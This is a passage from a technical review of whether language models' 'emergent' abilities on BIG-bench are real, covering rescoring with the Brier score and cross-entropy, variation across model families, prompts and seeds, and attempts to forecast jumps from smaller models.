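Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps where none had existed. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the curve jumped. This shows that the choice of score can produce a jump by itself, but not that LaMDA's or GPT-3's jumps arose this way.

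### What the Brier score rewards

LaMDA's outputs are available through BIG-bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore tasks on which its scores had jumped under multiple choice grade. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count this as three successes out of four, because in their view the Swahili proverbs task hadn't jumped under multiple choice grade to begin with.

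Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about which option is right. They compare two imaginary models on a test with four options, A to D, each of which is correct equally often. Whatever the question, one model puts 100 percent on A and the other puts 25 percent on each option.

The model that always picks A has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. The model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. The error halves, although both models are only guessing. Other scores treat the pair differently:

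| Score | Always 100% on A | Always 25% on each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with ties broken at random | 25% | 25% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Infinite | 1.39 |
| Average probability of the correct option | 25% | 25% |

The Brier score and cross-entropy both improve when a model that can't tell the options apart spreads its probability across them. The probabilities then reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately, but they don't help anyone who needs the right option. The average probability of the correct option doesn't improve from this spreading alone.

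Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing on a four-option test and ignore improvements that leave the score above it. When they reexamined the LaMDA curves, the smallest model's score of 0.25 on Swahili proverbs looked too good to be an ordinary Brier score, so they infer that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. On that scale, guessing scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing on the four tasks. If the inference is correct, the smooth part of each curve shows models approaching the guessing score, and the ability appears only in the largest model.

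However, a model can score worse than 0.75, the Brier score for giving four options equal probability, and still answer more questions correctly than guessing would. Suppose a model puts 100 percent on one option every time and is right on 40 percent of four-option questions. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though guessing would get only about 25 percent right. The Brier score depends on both how often the model favors the right answer and how accurate its confidence is, so it can hide an ability or suggest one that isn't there.

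### Turning points under continuous scores

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text and evaluated them about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. On MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy at all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The average probability the models gave the correct option followed the same pattern. The Brier score started improving earlier, but those early gains still left it worse than random guessing.

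This is strong evidence against the claim that multiple-choice scoring creates every plateau, because the average probability has no threshold and the objection about guessing doesn't apply to it. But the scores climbed gradually after the turning point, so the result supports emergence only in the sense of a plateau at chance followed by improvement, not a leap from failure to success.

Du and colleagues used continuous scores only on the two exam tests, so they did not test whether the plateau on three BIG-bench tasks remains when the scoring changes. The turning points they found on those tasks show only that it remains when the horizontal axis changes.

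It is also unclear what the models learned at the turning point on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute abrupt gains on this test to the answer format, arguing that a model must learn to reply with one of the listed options before its score can reflect what it knows. If they are right, the change in probabilities is real but may be weak evidence of when the models acquired the knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues found a sharp divide between success and failure that was not a product of all-or-nothing scoring, because it remained under continuous scores. They trained many copies of small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. Under exact match, the copies fell into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The two groups remained when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart to exact match. Two groups also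 remained on MMLU when they scored partly retrained Qwen models by the log-probability of the answer.

### Smoother scores can drift away from accuracy

Wu and Lo changed the Brier score so that it ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong options. They take the probability of the correct option as a share of the total for all listed options, subtract 1, square the result and reverse the sign, so that higher is better. (This reduces the problem that Du and colleagues raise but doesn't remove it. The two guessing models would score −0.75 and −0.56.)

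In Wu and Lo's study of 56 models, accuracy on Persian question answering, arithmetic and MMLU stayed flat and then rose sharply. Under the modified Brier score, performance on the Persian task improved smoothly, but arithmetic and MMLU still jumped. The study concentrates on multiple-choice tests, so its arithmetic result does not come from rescoring the exact-match curves for modified arithmetic.

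Scoring models by the raw probability they gave the correct option, without comparing it to the other options, also removed the jump in arithmetic, leaving only the one in MMLU. But this smoother score followed accuracy less closely, especially on the Persian task. On the hardest questions, the raw probability of every listed option was close to zero, so the score couldn't distinguish a model that was guessing from one that preferred a wrong answer. Leaving out the comparison between options makes a smooth curve easier to obtain, but that comparison determines whether the model answers correctly.

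Accuracy can also plateau because opposing changes cancel out. Wu and Lo sorted the questions in each task by how well models below the jump had done on them. As models grew, performance on the easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while performance on the hard ones fell, then rose. These trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the scale where total accuracy began to rise sharply.

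One MMLU question shows how a larger model can do worse. It asks from where to where heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models gave an average probability of 29 percent to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18 percent to the correct one. A model has to understand the sentence fairly well to make this mistake. So even when a partial-credit total jumps, the models' behavior may already have been changing with size before the jump.

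### Cross-entropy and its bend

Wei and colleagues used cross-entropy to look for improvement that the usual scores might miss on six tasks that they consider emergent for LaMDA. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the usual scores were close to chance, but cross-entropy improved on all six tasks. This suggests that the models were already getting better over that range.

It is less certain what the improvement in cross-entropy reflects. On the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues observe that larger models give less extreme probabilities, the same effect behind the objection to the Brier score. On a two-option task, a model that puts 99 percent on an option picked at random has an average cross-entropy of 2.31. A larger model that also picks at random but puts only 60 percent on its choice averages 0.71. Both models are right half the time, and both have a higher cross-entropy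 than the 0.69 that comes from putting 50 percent on each option.

Something similar can happen with written answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a million numbers has a cross-entropy of 13.8 on an arithmetic question. If it learns only that the answer has three digits, 900 candidates remain and its cross-entropy falls to 6.8, though it has done no arithmetic. Early improvement in cross-entropy shows that scale is improving the model's predictions, but not that the model has begun to do the sum.

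On the three written-answer tasks (modified arithmetic, transliteration and word unscrambling), the cross-entropy curve also has an "elbow", a bend at the model size where the error rate starts to drop. In his 2023 post, Wei describes the cross-entropy curve for modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the exact-match curve. For transliteration, he finds a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

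The bend is hard to reconcile with the power-law explanation of exact-match jumps. Under a power law, every doubling of model size removes the same fraction of the loss, so a loss of 8 might fall to 4, then 2, then 1. Each drop is smaller than the last, so a loss that starts falling faster partway along doesn't follow a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only as an illustration. They also mention a rival account by Caballero and colleagues, in which the loss follows one power law up to some scale and a different one after it. On that account, the change in the model is real. Transliteration is the best BIG-bench candidate for such a change, because its cross-entropy curve bends and its performance jumps even under scores that give some credit for partly correct sentences.

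### When only the exact answer counts

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth when the tasks are scored differently, but argues that they still matter. An almost correct answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't help the person who asked, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Developers also work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark should measure what people want from a model.

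He concedes that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Cross-entropy had improved early in his own experiments, yet he couldn't use it to predict where the jump would come. On this view, researchers need to forecast the score before the large model exists, not just redraw the curve afterward.

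The sceptics can answer that they never proposed abandoning exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the task and the score as separate choices, and advise anyone who chooses accuracy to account for its effect on the curve and use enough questions to detect low success rates. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly takes their argument to be that if abilities are called emergent because they are unpredictable, that reason no longer holds once a continuous score makes them predictable. This is a fair reply to Wei, whose definition of emergence includes unpredictability.

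This argument depends on smooth curves being predictable, however, and later work by the same sceptics weakens that assumption. In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continuous scores such as the Brier score are not enough to restore predictability. Suppose a model puts 40 percent on the correct option of a four-option question. It answers correctly if the other 60 percent is spread evenly across the wrong options, but incorrectly if it is all on one of them. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and errors in those predictions don't simply cancel out across a test.

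Wei and the sceptics can both be right about the same arithmetic task, because the share of correct digits may rise gradually with model size while the share of fully correct sums climbs steeply. Fully correct sums matter more when deciding whether to rely on a model for arithmetic, but digit accuracy is the better measure for spotting early signs of the ability in small models.

Recent work mostly agrees that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reaches this conclusion because sharp transitions also appear in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models learned almost nothing from the biographies until they reached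 a certain size, or until the biographies made up a large enough share of the text. Both transitions appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure.

Berti and colleagues also describe a contrary finding by Sun and Wang (2025), who examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, and found no sharp transition on any of them, even with ordinary scoring. But Sun and Wang pooled many model families and fitted smooth curves to the results. If each family jumps at a different size, pooling them will produce a gradual rise, so the study doesn't rule out jumps within a family.

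*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent: use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal changes that precede the jump. No BIG-bench task in these experiments has passed all of them. The experiments rescored at most 18 BIG-bench tasks, or fewer if any task was used more than once, whereas Wei and colleagues labelled 67 as emergent. The share of those 67 jumps that would remain under partial-credit scoring is still unknown.

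## Does a task keep its label across models, prompts and training runs?

A task's label often changes when its scaling curve comes from different models, a different prompt or a different training run. These changes alter the models' answers, unlike rescoring.

### Models of different makes

PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. The tasks include understanding metaphors, GRE reading comprehension, logic grid puzzles, spotting anachronisms and naming films from emojis. Wei and colleagues list them to show that scale isn't the only factor in emergence.

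| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 780 billion | 12.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 674 billion | 4.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 300 billion | 1.7 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training data was better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or because of design differences such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Digit splitting can't explain much here, because none of the 14 tasks is mainly arithmetic. The extra languages probably can't either, because only one task is in Persian. PaLM was also trained on far more text per parameter, which could have helped on all 14 tasks. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, since that would mean training a large model for each one.

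U-PaLM comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its developers trained the finished PaLM models a little more on the same text, but with a different objective. The models had to fill in missing passages and could read the opening part of a text in both directions instead of only left to right. The extra training added about 1 percent to the compute used for the 62-billion-parameter model and about 0.1 percent for the largest model.

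*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* reports that, with extra training, scores on three BIG-bench tasks began to rise sharply at 62 billion parameters instead of 540 billion. The tasks were what-if questions, fact verification and finding the odd metaphor out. At 540 billion parameters, the two versions of the model scored almost the same on the metaphor task (87.2 and 87.5 percent) and on the what-if questions (97.7 and 100 percent).

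The 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM also beat the largest PaLM model on navigate and on naming shapes from drawing instructions. On navigate, the largest PaLM was easy to beat because it scored only five points above guessing. The developers had chosen many of the tasks because PaLM's smaller models did badly on them, so some of those scores may have been unusually low, and a second attempt would probably have scored higher anyway.

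### The same tasks on OPT

Meta's OPT models all use the same training text and tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing most other models of that period. Of 74 multiple-choice tasks, Xia and colleagues picked out 12 as linear on OPT and six as breakthroughs.

These numbers count only the tasks selected as clear cases. The other 56 tasks are in neither group, so the study doesn't show that 16 percent of the tasks were linear and 8 percent abrupt, or that linear tasks were twice as common as abrupt ones.

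The next table compares the 18 selected tasks with the hand-made labels that Wei and colleagues based on GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM.

| Label on OPT | Smooth by hand | Emergent by hand | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 15 tasks that are smooth or emergent in the hand-made lists, ten have the matching label on OPT. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, about eight would match by chance. Fifteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but even a clear shape on OPT seems weak evidence about the shape on other model families. The three tasks that are linear on OPT but emergent in the hand-made lists are figure-of-speech detection, misconceptions and strange stories.

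The shape of a curve also depends on when training stops. OPT models of different sizes had about the same average performance on the 74 tasks when their validation perplexity was the same. At equal training compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the 125-million-parameter model. A curve for equal compute would therefore mostly slope downwards, even though the finished models improve with size.

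In the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models, the correct options on the six breakthrough tasks start to become clearly more probable than the incorrect ones once perplexity falls below 8. Accuracy starts to climb steeply at the same point. On the linear tasks, correct and incorrect options first become more probable together, and a gap opens between them only near the end of the curve. Since the incorrect options also become more probable, the gains don't come from the models assigning them lower probability.

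Xia and colleagues also followed each breakthrough task through training and found that models picked it up gradually. They conclude that a jump between finished models can turn into smooth growth when performance is measured at more points. The evidence for single tasks is less clear because their scores fluctuate a lot from one checkpoint to the next, which could hide a small jump. An average over six tasks could also rise smoothly if each task jumped at a different time.

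### Prompts that include reasoning

The usual BIG-bench prompt shows a few questions with their answers and nothing in between. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples also include the reasoning steps, so the model tends to write out steps of its own before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of prompt on GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM and two other models. (Jason Wei was the lead author of both this paper and the one with the hand-made lists.)

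On many reasoning tasks, scores rose steeply with model size under chain-of-thought prompts but stayed flat under direct prompts. Two invented tasks show this most clearly. One asks the model to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the other asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. When the test questions had more steps than the solved examples, direct prompts failed on both tasks, while chain-of-thought scores rose with model size.

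Chain-of-thought prompts helped only at around 100 billion parameters, and they lowered the scores of most models below 10 billion. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. These prompts therefore seem more likely to make a flat task abrupt than linear.

Chain-of-thought prompts can also make a rising curve steeper by lowering the scores of the smallest models. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) gives BIG-Bench Hard scores for an 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. Its average fell from 36.2 percent with direct prompts to 30.5 percent with chain-of-thought prompts. The score fell from 27.2 percent to zero on one task but rose from 14.4 to 25.6 percent on another.

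The chain-of-thought experiments included only two BIG-bench tasks, date understanding and sports understanding (judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible). Neither task had a flat scaling curve without chain-of-thought prompting. With reasoning steps, the largest PaLM model scored 95.4 percent on sports understanding, compared with 84 percent for an unaided sports enthusiast.

However, some of BIG-bench's flat tasks closely resemble the coin task. In web of lies, people say whether others lie or tell the truth, and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. Each liar reverses the answer, just as each flip turns the coin over. A prompt that works for coins would probably help here too, at least in a large model.

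Later scores on BIG-Bench Hard can't isolate the effect of the prompt. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat human raters on 17 of the 23 tasks, but GPT-4's training also differs from that of the 2022 models.

The wording of the steps matters as well. On the coin task, LaMDA's largest model scored 50 percent with direct prompts, the same as guessing. It scored 99.6 percent with reasoning steps written by one co-author and 71.4 percent with steps written by another. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the task would have looked impossible for the model.

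Direct prompts can be just as sensitive to small changes. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which changing only the order of the solved examples moved GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 54.3 percent, about chance, to 93.4 percent, nearly the best score any model had achieved at the time.

It is debatable whether a task is still the same task when the model writes out reasoning steps. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave its reasoning after the answer, its scores were about the same as with direct prompts. The model evidently has to use the written steps to reach the answer. This fits the idea that a model with a limited number of layers can do only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something down. A flat curve under direct prompts may then accurately show what a model can do without writing out steps,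 but it doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

### Random seeds

Training starts from random parameter values and uses the training text in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing the seed gives a new training run with the same design and data. Developers usually train a large model only once at each size.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models, with 250 training runs at each size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and has to write out every number from one to the other. The models trained on sequences of up to length 30 and were tested on length 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits.

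For each seed, Zhao and colleagues drew a scaling curve and calculated its linearity and breakthroughness. On counting, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear one, although the task, data and settings were the same. These are the extremes of a large sample, so they don't show what is typical. Neither seed is special, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, one per size.

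The curves vary so much because, at many model sizes, the runs fall into two groups, one that handles the longer problems well and one that mostly fails. A curve jumps when one model comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one, and it moves gradually when neighbouring models come from the same group.

Training only one model at each size can be misleading. Suppose a successful run scores 100, a failed run scores 0, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes.

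| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 75 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average is a straight line with a linearity of 4, the highest possible for four steps, but no single curve looks like it. Weighted by probability, three quarters of the possible curves jump once from 0 to 100, at any of the four steps, and stay there, like A and B. Each of these has a linearity of only 2. The remaining quarter fall back at least once, like C.

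The real results for addition were similar. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

That exception shows a real threshold. The successful group appeared suddenly, once the network had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on). But most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger. Wei and colleagues could be right that an ability needs a minimum size, even if the size at which a single curve jumps is larger than that minimum.

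A task can also appear to get worse with scale because the odds that a training run succeeds change. On counting, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks became wider, but among runs that scored above 50 percent it improved throughout. Zhao and colleagues think that switching between runs above and below that threshold also explains the up-and-down curves of some BIG-bench tasks with low linearity. This is plausible, but nobody has retrained the BIG-bench models to check.

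The two groups still appear when scoring is continuous, but the type of test may partly explain them. Networks that have mastered problems of one length often perform very differently from one another on longer ones, and GPT-3's jump on three-digit sums may have had little to do with length.

In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent. Six-layer models varied more. Most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

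### Repeated runs of language models

Training a full-sized language model dozens of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored at about chance or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored at about chance or higher with the 10 percent mixture.

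The split at 10 percent was also statistically significant in the loss on the answers (p < 0.001), but the loss on ordinary training text formed only one group. So the split was specific to the test and didn't come from some runs being worse overall.

This experiment provides limited evidence about BIG-bench because the models kept nearly everything they had learned in their original training. The restarts therefore test whether models can recover an ability rather than learn it from scratch. Most recovered only part of their original MMLU performance. The smaller model also trained for two passes through the data and the larger for five, so size may not be the only reason their results differ.

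The group near zero had failed to answer in the required format, since random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. BIG-bench's multiple choice grade considers only the listed options, so the same failure would give a score around chance. The Qwen result shows that luck can decide whether a model learns an answer format, but it is much weaker evidence that luck decides whether a model knows the answers.

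Full training runs of real language models give better evidence, though only for simple tests. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test shows the model a sequence of numbers, begins to repeat it and checks whether the model's most likely next token continues the pattern. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, but all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

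The runs learned at different points in training, with larger models learning earlier on average. Within one run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues traced this jump to attention. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, which recovered most of the improvement.

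These sudden jumps may be compatible with the gradual learning in OPT. Baherwani and colleagues tested mainly one prompt at a time because different prompts have slightly different turning points, and an average over a whole BIG-bench task could rise gradually even if performance on each question jumped suddenly. The Pythia results also suggest that some failed runs might succeed with more training. The largest of these models has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the GPT-3 model that first managed modified arithmetic, so it is uncertain how much the seed matters at the GPT-3 model's size.

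### What one run per size is worth

The published BIG-bench curves provide one indirect check on luck. If the chance of success rose slowly over several model sizes, some larger models should fail after smaller ones had succeeded, as in curve C. This didn't happen on modified arithmetic, where the two largest models in both the GPT-3 and LaMDA families beat chance and all the smaller ones failed. Luck may still have affected the model size at which each jump came, but it is unlikely to have produced the jumps, because both families show the same clean pattern.

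This check isn't possible for most emergent tasks, because the first model to succeed was the largest in its family. It would help to see a jump on the same task in a second family, or to have a few more runs at the sizes on either side of the jump. If half of all runs at some size succeed, three runs will all have the same result a quarter of the time, but ten will do so only about once in 500.

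Success is stronger evidence than failure, because one model that clearly beats chance on a large test proves that a model of that size can do the task, while one that scores at chance may have had an unlucky seed, an unsuitable prompt, too little training or a poor objective. The label "emergent" depends partly on failures, because the small models must lack the ability, and the label "flat" depends on them entirely. A failure in a single run with a single prompt shows only that the model failed under those conditions, so the plateau is the least certain part of either label.

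## Can the abrupt tasks be predicted from smaller models?

Researchers can often predict scores on abrupt tasks once some of the smaller models have begun to improve. Predicting a jump before any of them has improved is much harder, and the few attempts cover only a handful of tasks.

Some of the most impressive figures for prediction accuracy come from filling gaps in known results, which is easier than forecasting scores for a model size that nobody has trained yet, as a developer planning a new model needs to do. For example, a missing score for a mid-sized GPT-3 model is fairly easy to guess from the scores of the larger and smaller GPT-3 models.

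### Filling gaps in the BIG-bench records

Ye and colleagues trained several kinds of predictor on their 56,143 BIG-bench records. Each predicts a score between 0 and 1 from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. In the basic test, they hid a random tenth of the records and predicted those scores from the other records. A small neural network, one of the two best predictors, had a typical error of 5 percentage points. Its R-squared was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average score. On the tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, R-squared was 0.94, compared with 0.95 on the other tasks.

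Much of that figure reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. A baseline that assumes a better model gains the same number of points on every task reaches an R-squared of 0.71, even though it can't represent a jump on just one task. Within individual tasks, the correlation between the neural network's predictions and the true scores averaged 0.82.

Modified arithmetic was among the five most predictable tasks, along with the steadily improving qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings, probably because the training records included very similar runs. If the hidden record is a GPT-3 model's score with two solved examples, the predictor may already have that model's scores with one and three examples, as well as scores from other model families that jumped on the same task. It can then reproduce a jump that is already in the data. This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues' claim that nobody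 could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from smaller models.

Ye and colleagues also hid larger blocks of records, and in an appendix they tried real forecasts.

| Hidden records | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 |
| All prompt lengths for one model on one task | 0.93 |
| All sizes of one family on one task | 0.89 |
| Several families on several tasks | 0.86 |
| All results for the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
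| All results for the largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

Even in the fourth row, the predictor's training data included results for the hidden families on other tasks and for other families on the hidden tasks. The last two rows come closest to what a developer needs, and their typical errors were 13 points for GPT-3 and 27 for PaLM. The PaLM forecast was almost useless, because predicting PaLM's true average score for every record would have given an error of about 29 points.

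GPT-3 was probably easier to predict than PaLM because the training records still included larger models from other families. PaLM's largest model had no counterpart of similar size, and many emergent tasks first emerged with it. But part of the failure came from the predictor itself. When Ye and colleagues used a tenth of the PaLM results only to choose among versions of the predictor, R-squared on the rest rose from 0.15 to 0.57. In the harder gap-filling tests, the predictor also tended to overestimate scores and sometimes predicted jumps that never happened.

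### Extending an S-curve

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) focuses on forecasting, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures that span five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training data, then converted that loss into the compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach it. They fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores, extended it, and compared it with the stronger models' scores.

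Forecasts of average performance on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute had a mean error of 6 percentage points. Individual BIG-bench tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but some had much larger errors, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts still beat a simple baseline that used each task's average.

Epoch AI found that the method needs some progress to be visible already. Two invented S-curves show why:

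| Training compute (FLOPs) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10²² | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 10²³ | 12% | 5% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 18% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models could easily get the same scores under either curve. A forecaster who had only those scores couldn't tell whether the largest model would score 18 or 50 percent.

Predicting task scores from loss is also difficult. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow a regular scaling law for loss, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. The law wasn't visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it appeared with 64, and 256 gave an accurate fit. Small errors still compound when researchers extend the fit to larger models. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal scores either. Xu, Chen and colleagues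 (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that smaller models could score higher on C-Eval than larger ones with the same training loss.

### Using scores on other tests

Training compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different families. OPT's 66-billion-parameter model used more training compute than Qwen1.5's 4-billion-parameter model, but it scored 27 percent on MMLU, close to guessing, while the Qwen model scored 57 percent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore replaced compute with measures of what a model can already do.

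They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, school mathematics and programming. Three weighted sums of these scores captured about 97 percent of the variation between models. The first roughly represents general ability, the second reasoning and the third programming. Within a family, each sum rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted this formula:

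score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three sums, the β's and α are constants fitted to the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve.

They tested the formula on four BIG-bench tasks from the emergent lists. For word unscrambling and Persian question answering, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, too many of the 47 models already scored nearly perfectly, so they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute and dropped the school mathematics test from the eight. The typical errors below, in percentage points, are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

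| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from the three sums |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The forecasts extended to models trained with much more compute. Llama-3 70B, one of the later models, used 75 times as much as Llama-2 7B. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted the newer results well, which rules out the worry that they had tuned the method to known results. For word unscrambling, the forecast is also the kind Wei had asked for, because it predicts the exact-match score itself rather than a smoother substitute.

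But the method requires the stronger model's scores on the other tests, so the model must already exist. To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer would first have to extrapolate the three sums from compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't directly apply to pretraining decisions. Some of the weaker models also scored slightly above chance, so the forecasts started from scores that had already begun to rise.

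### Finding progress on the plateau

Hu and colleagues tried to detect that early progress with repeated sampling. If a model needs K attempts to get r right answers to a question, where r is one or two, its estimated success rate is r / K.

Hu and colleagues' formula for the success rate, P = exp(−c × N^(−α)), becomes a straight line when log(−log P) is plotted against log N, so a line fitted to small models can be extended to larger ones. They trained two series of models on different data and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how the 2.4-billion-parameter model would perform. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the whole test. Because questions differ in difficulty, they made another by fitting a separate curve to each question.

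| Task | Actual success rate | Single curve | Curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is an error of 0.05 percent for writing code in the first series. Emoji movie is the only one of these tasks on the emergent lists, and the forecasts for it were off by 9 percent with a single curve and 19 percent with a separate curve for each question.

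Of the three methods tested on emergent tasks, this is the purest forecast, because it requires no information about the larger model except its size. It also forecasts the shortest distance ahead. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used in the fit, and it still failed on more than 99 percent of its attempts at emoji movie. So Hu and colleagues predicted progress along the plateau, not a jump. Extending their single curve for emoji movie to 540 billion parameters, the size of the largest PaLM model, gives a success rate of only about 5 percent. If a model of that size did much better, the curve would have to steepen before that point.

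Hu and colleagues found accelerated emergence, where the performance curve steepens as models grow, on five of eight BIG-bench tasks that require models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step reasoning can't explain this acceleration if success on each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest one limits progress, so growth slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same task. One may work best in small models while another improves faster and overtakes it in large ones. Scores from small models would then be little help in predicting the second circuit's performance, and a curve fitted to them would miss the jump. The evidence for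 this is thin, because each task had only 20 questions and they tested the idea by checking whether a two-circuit curve fitted the scores.

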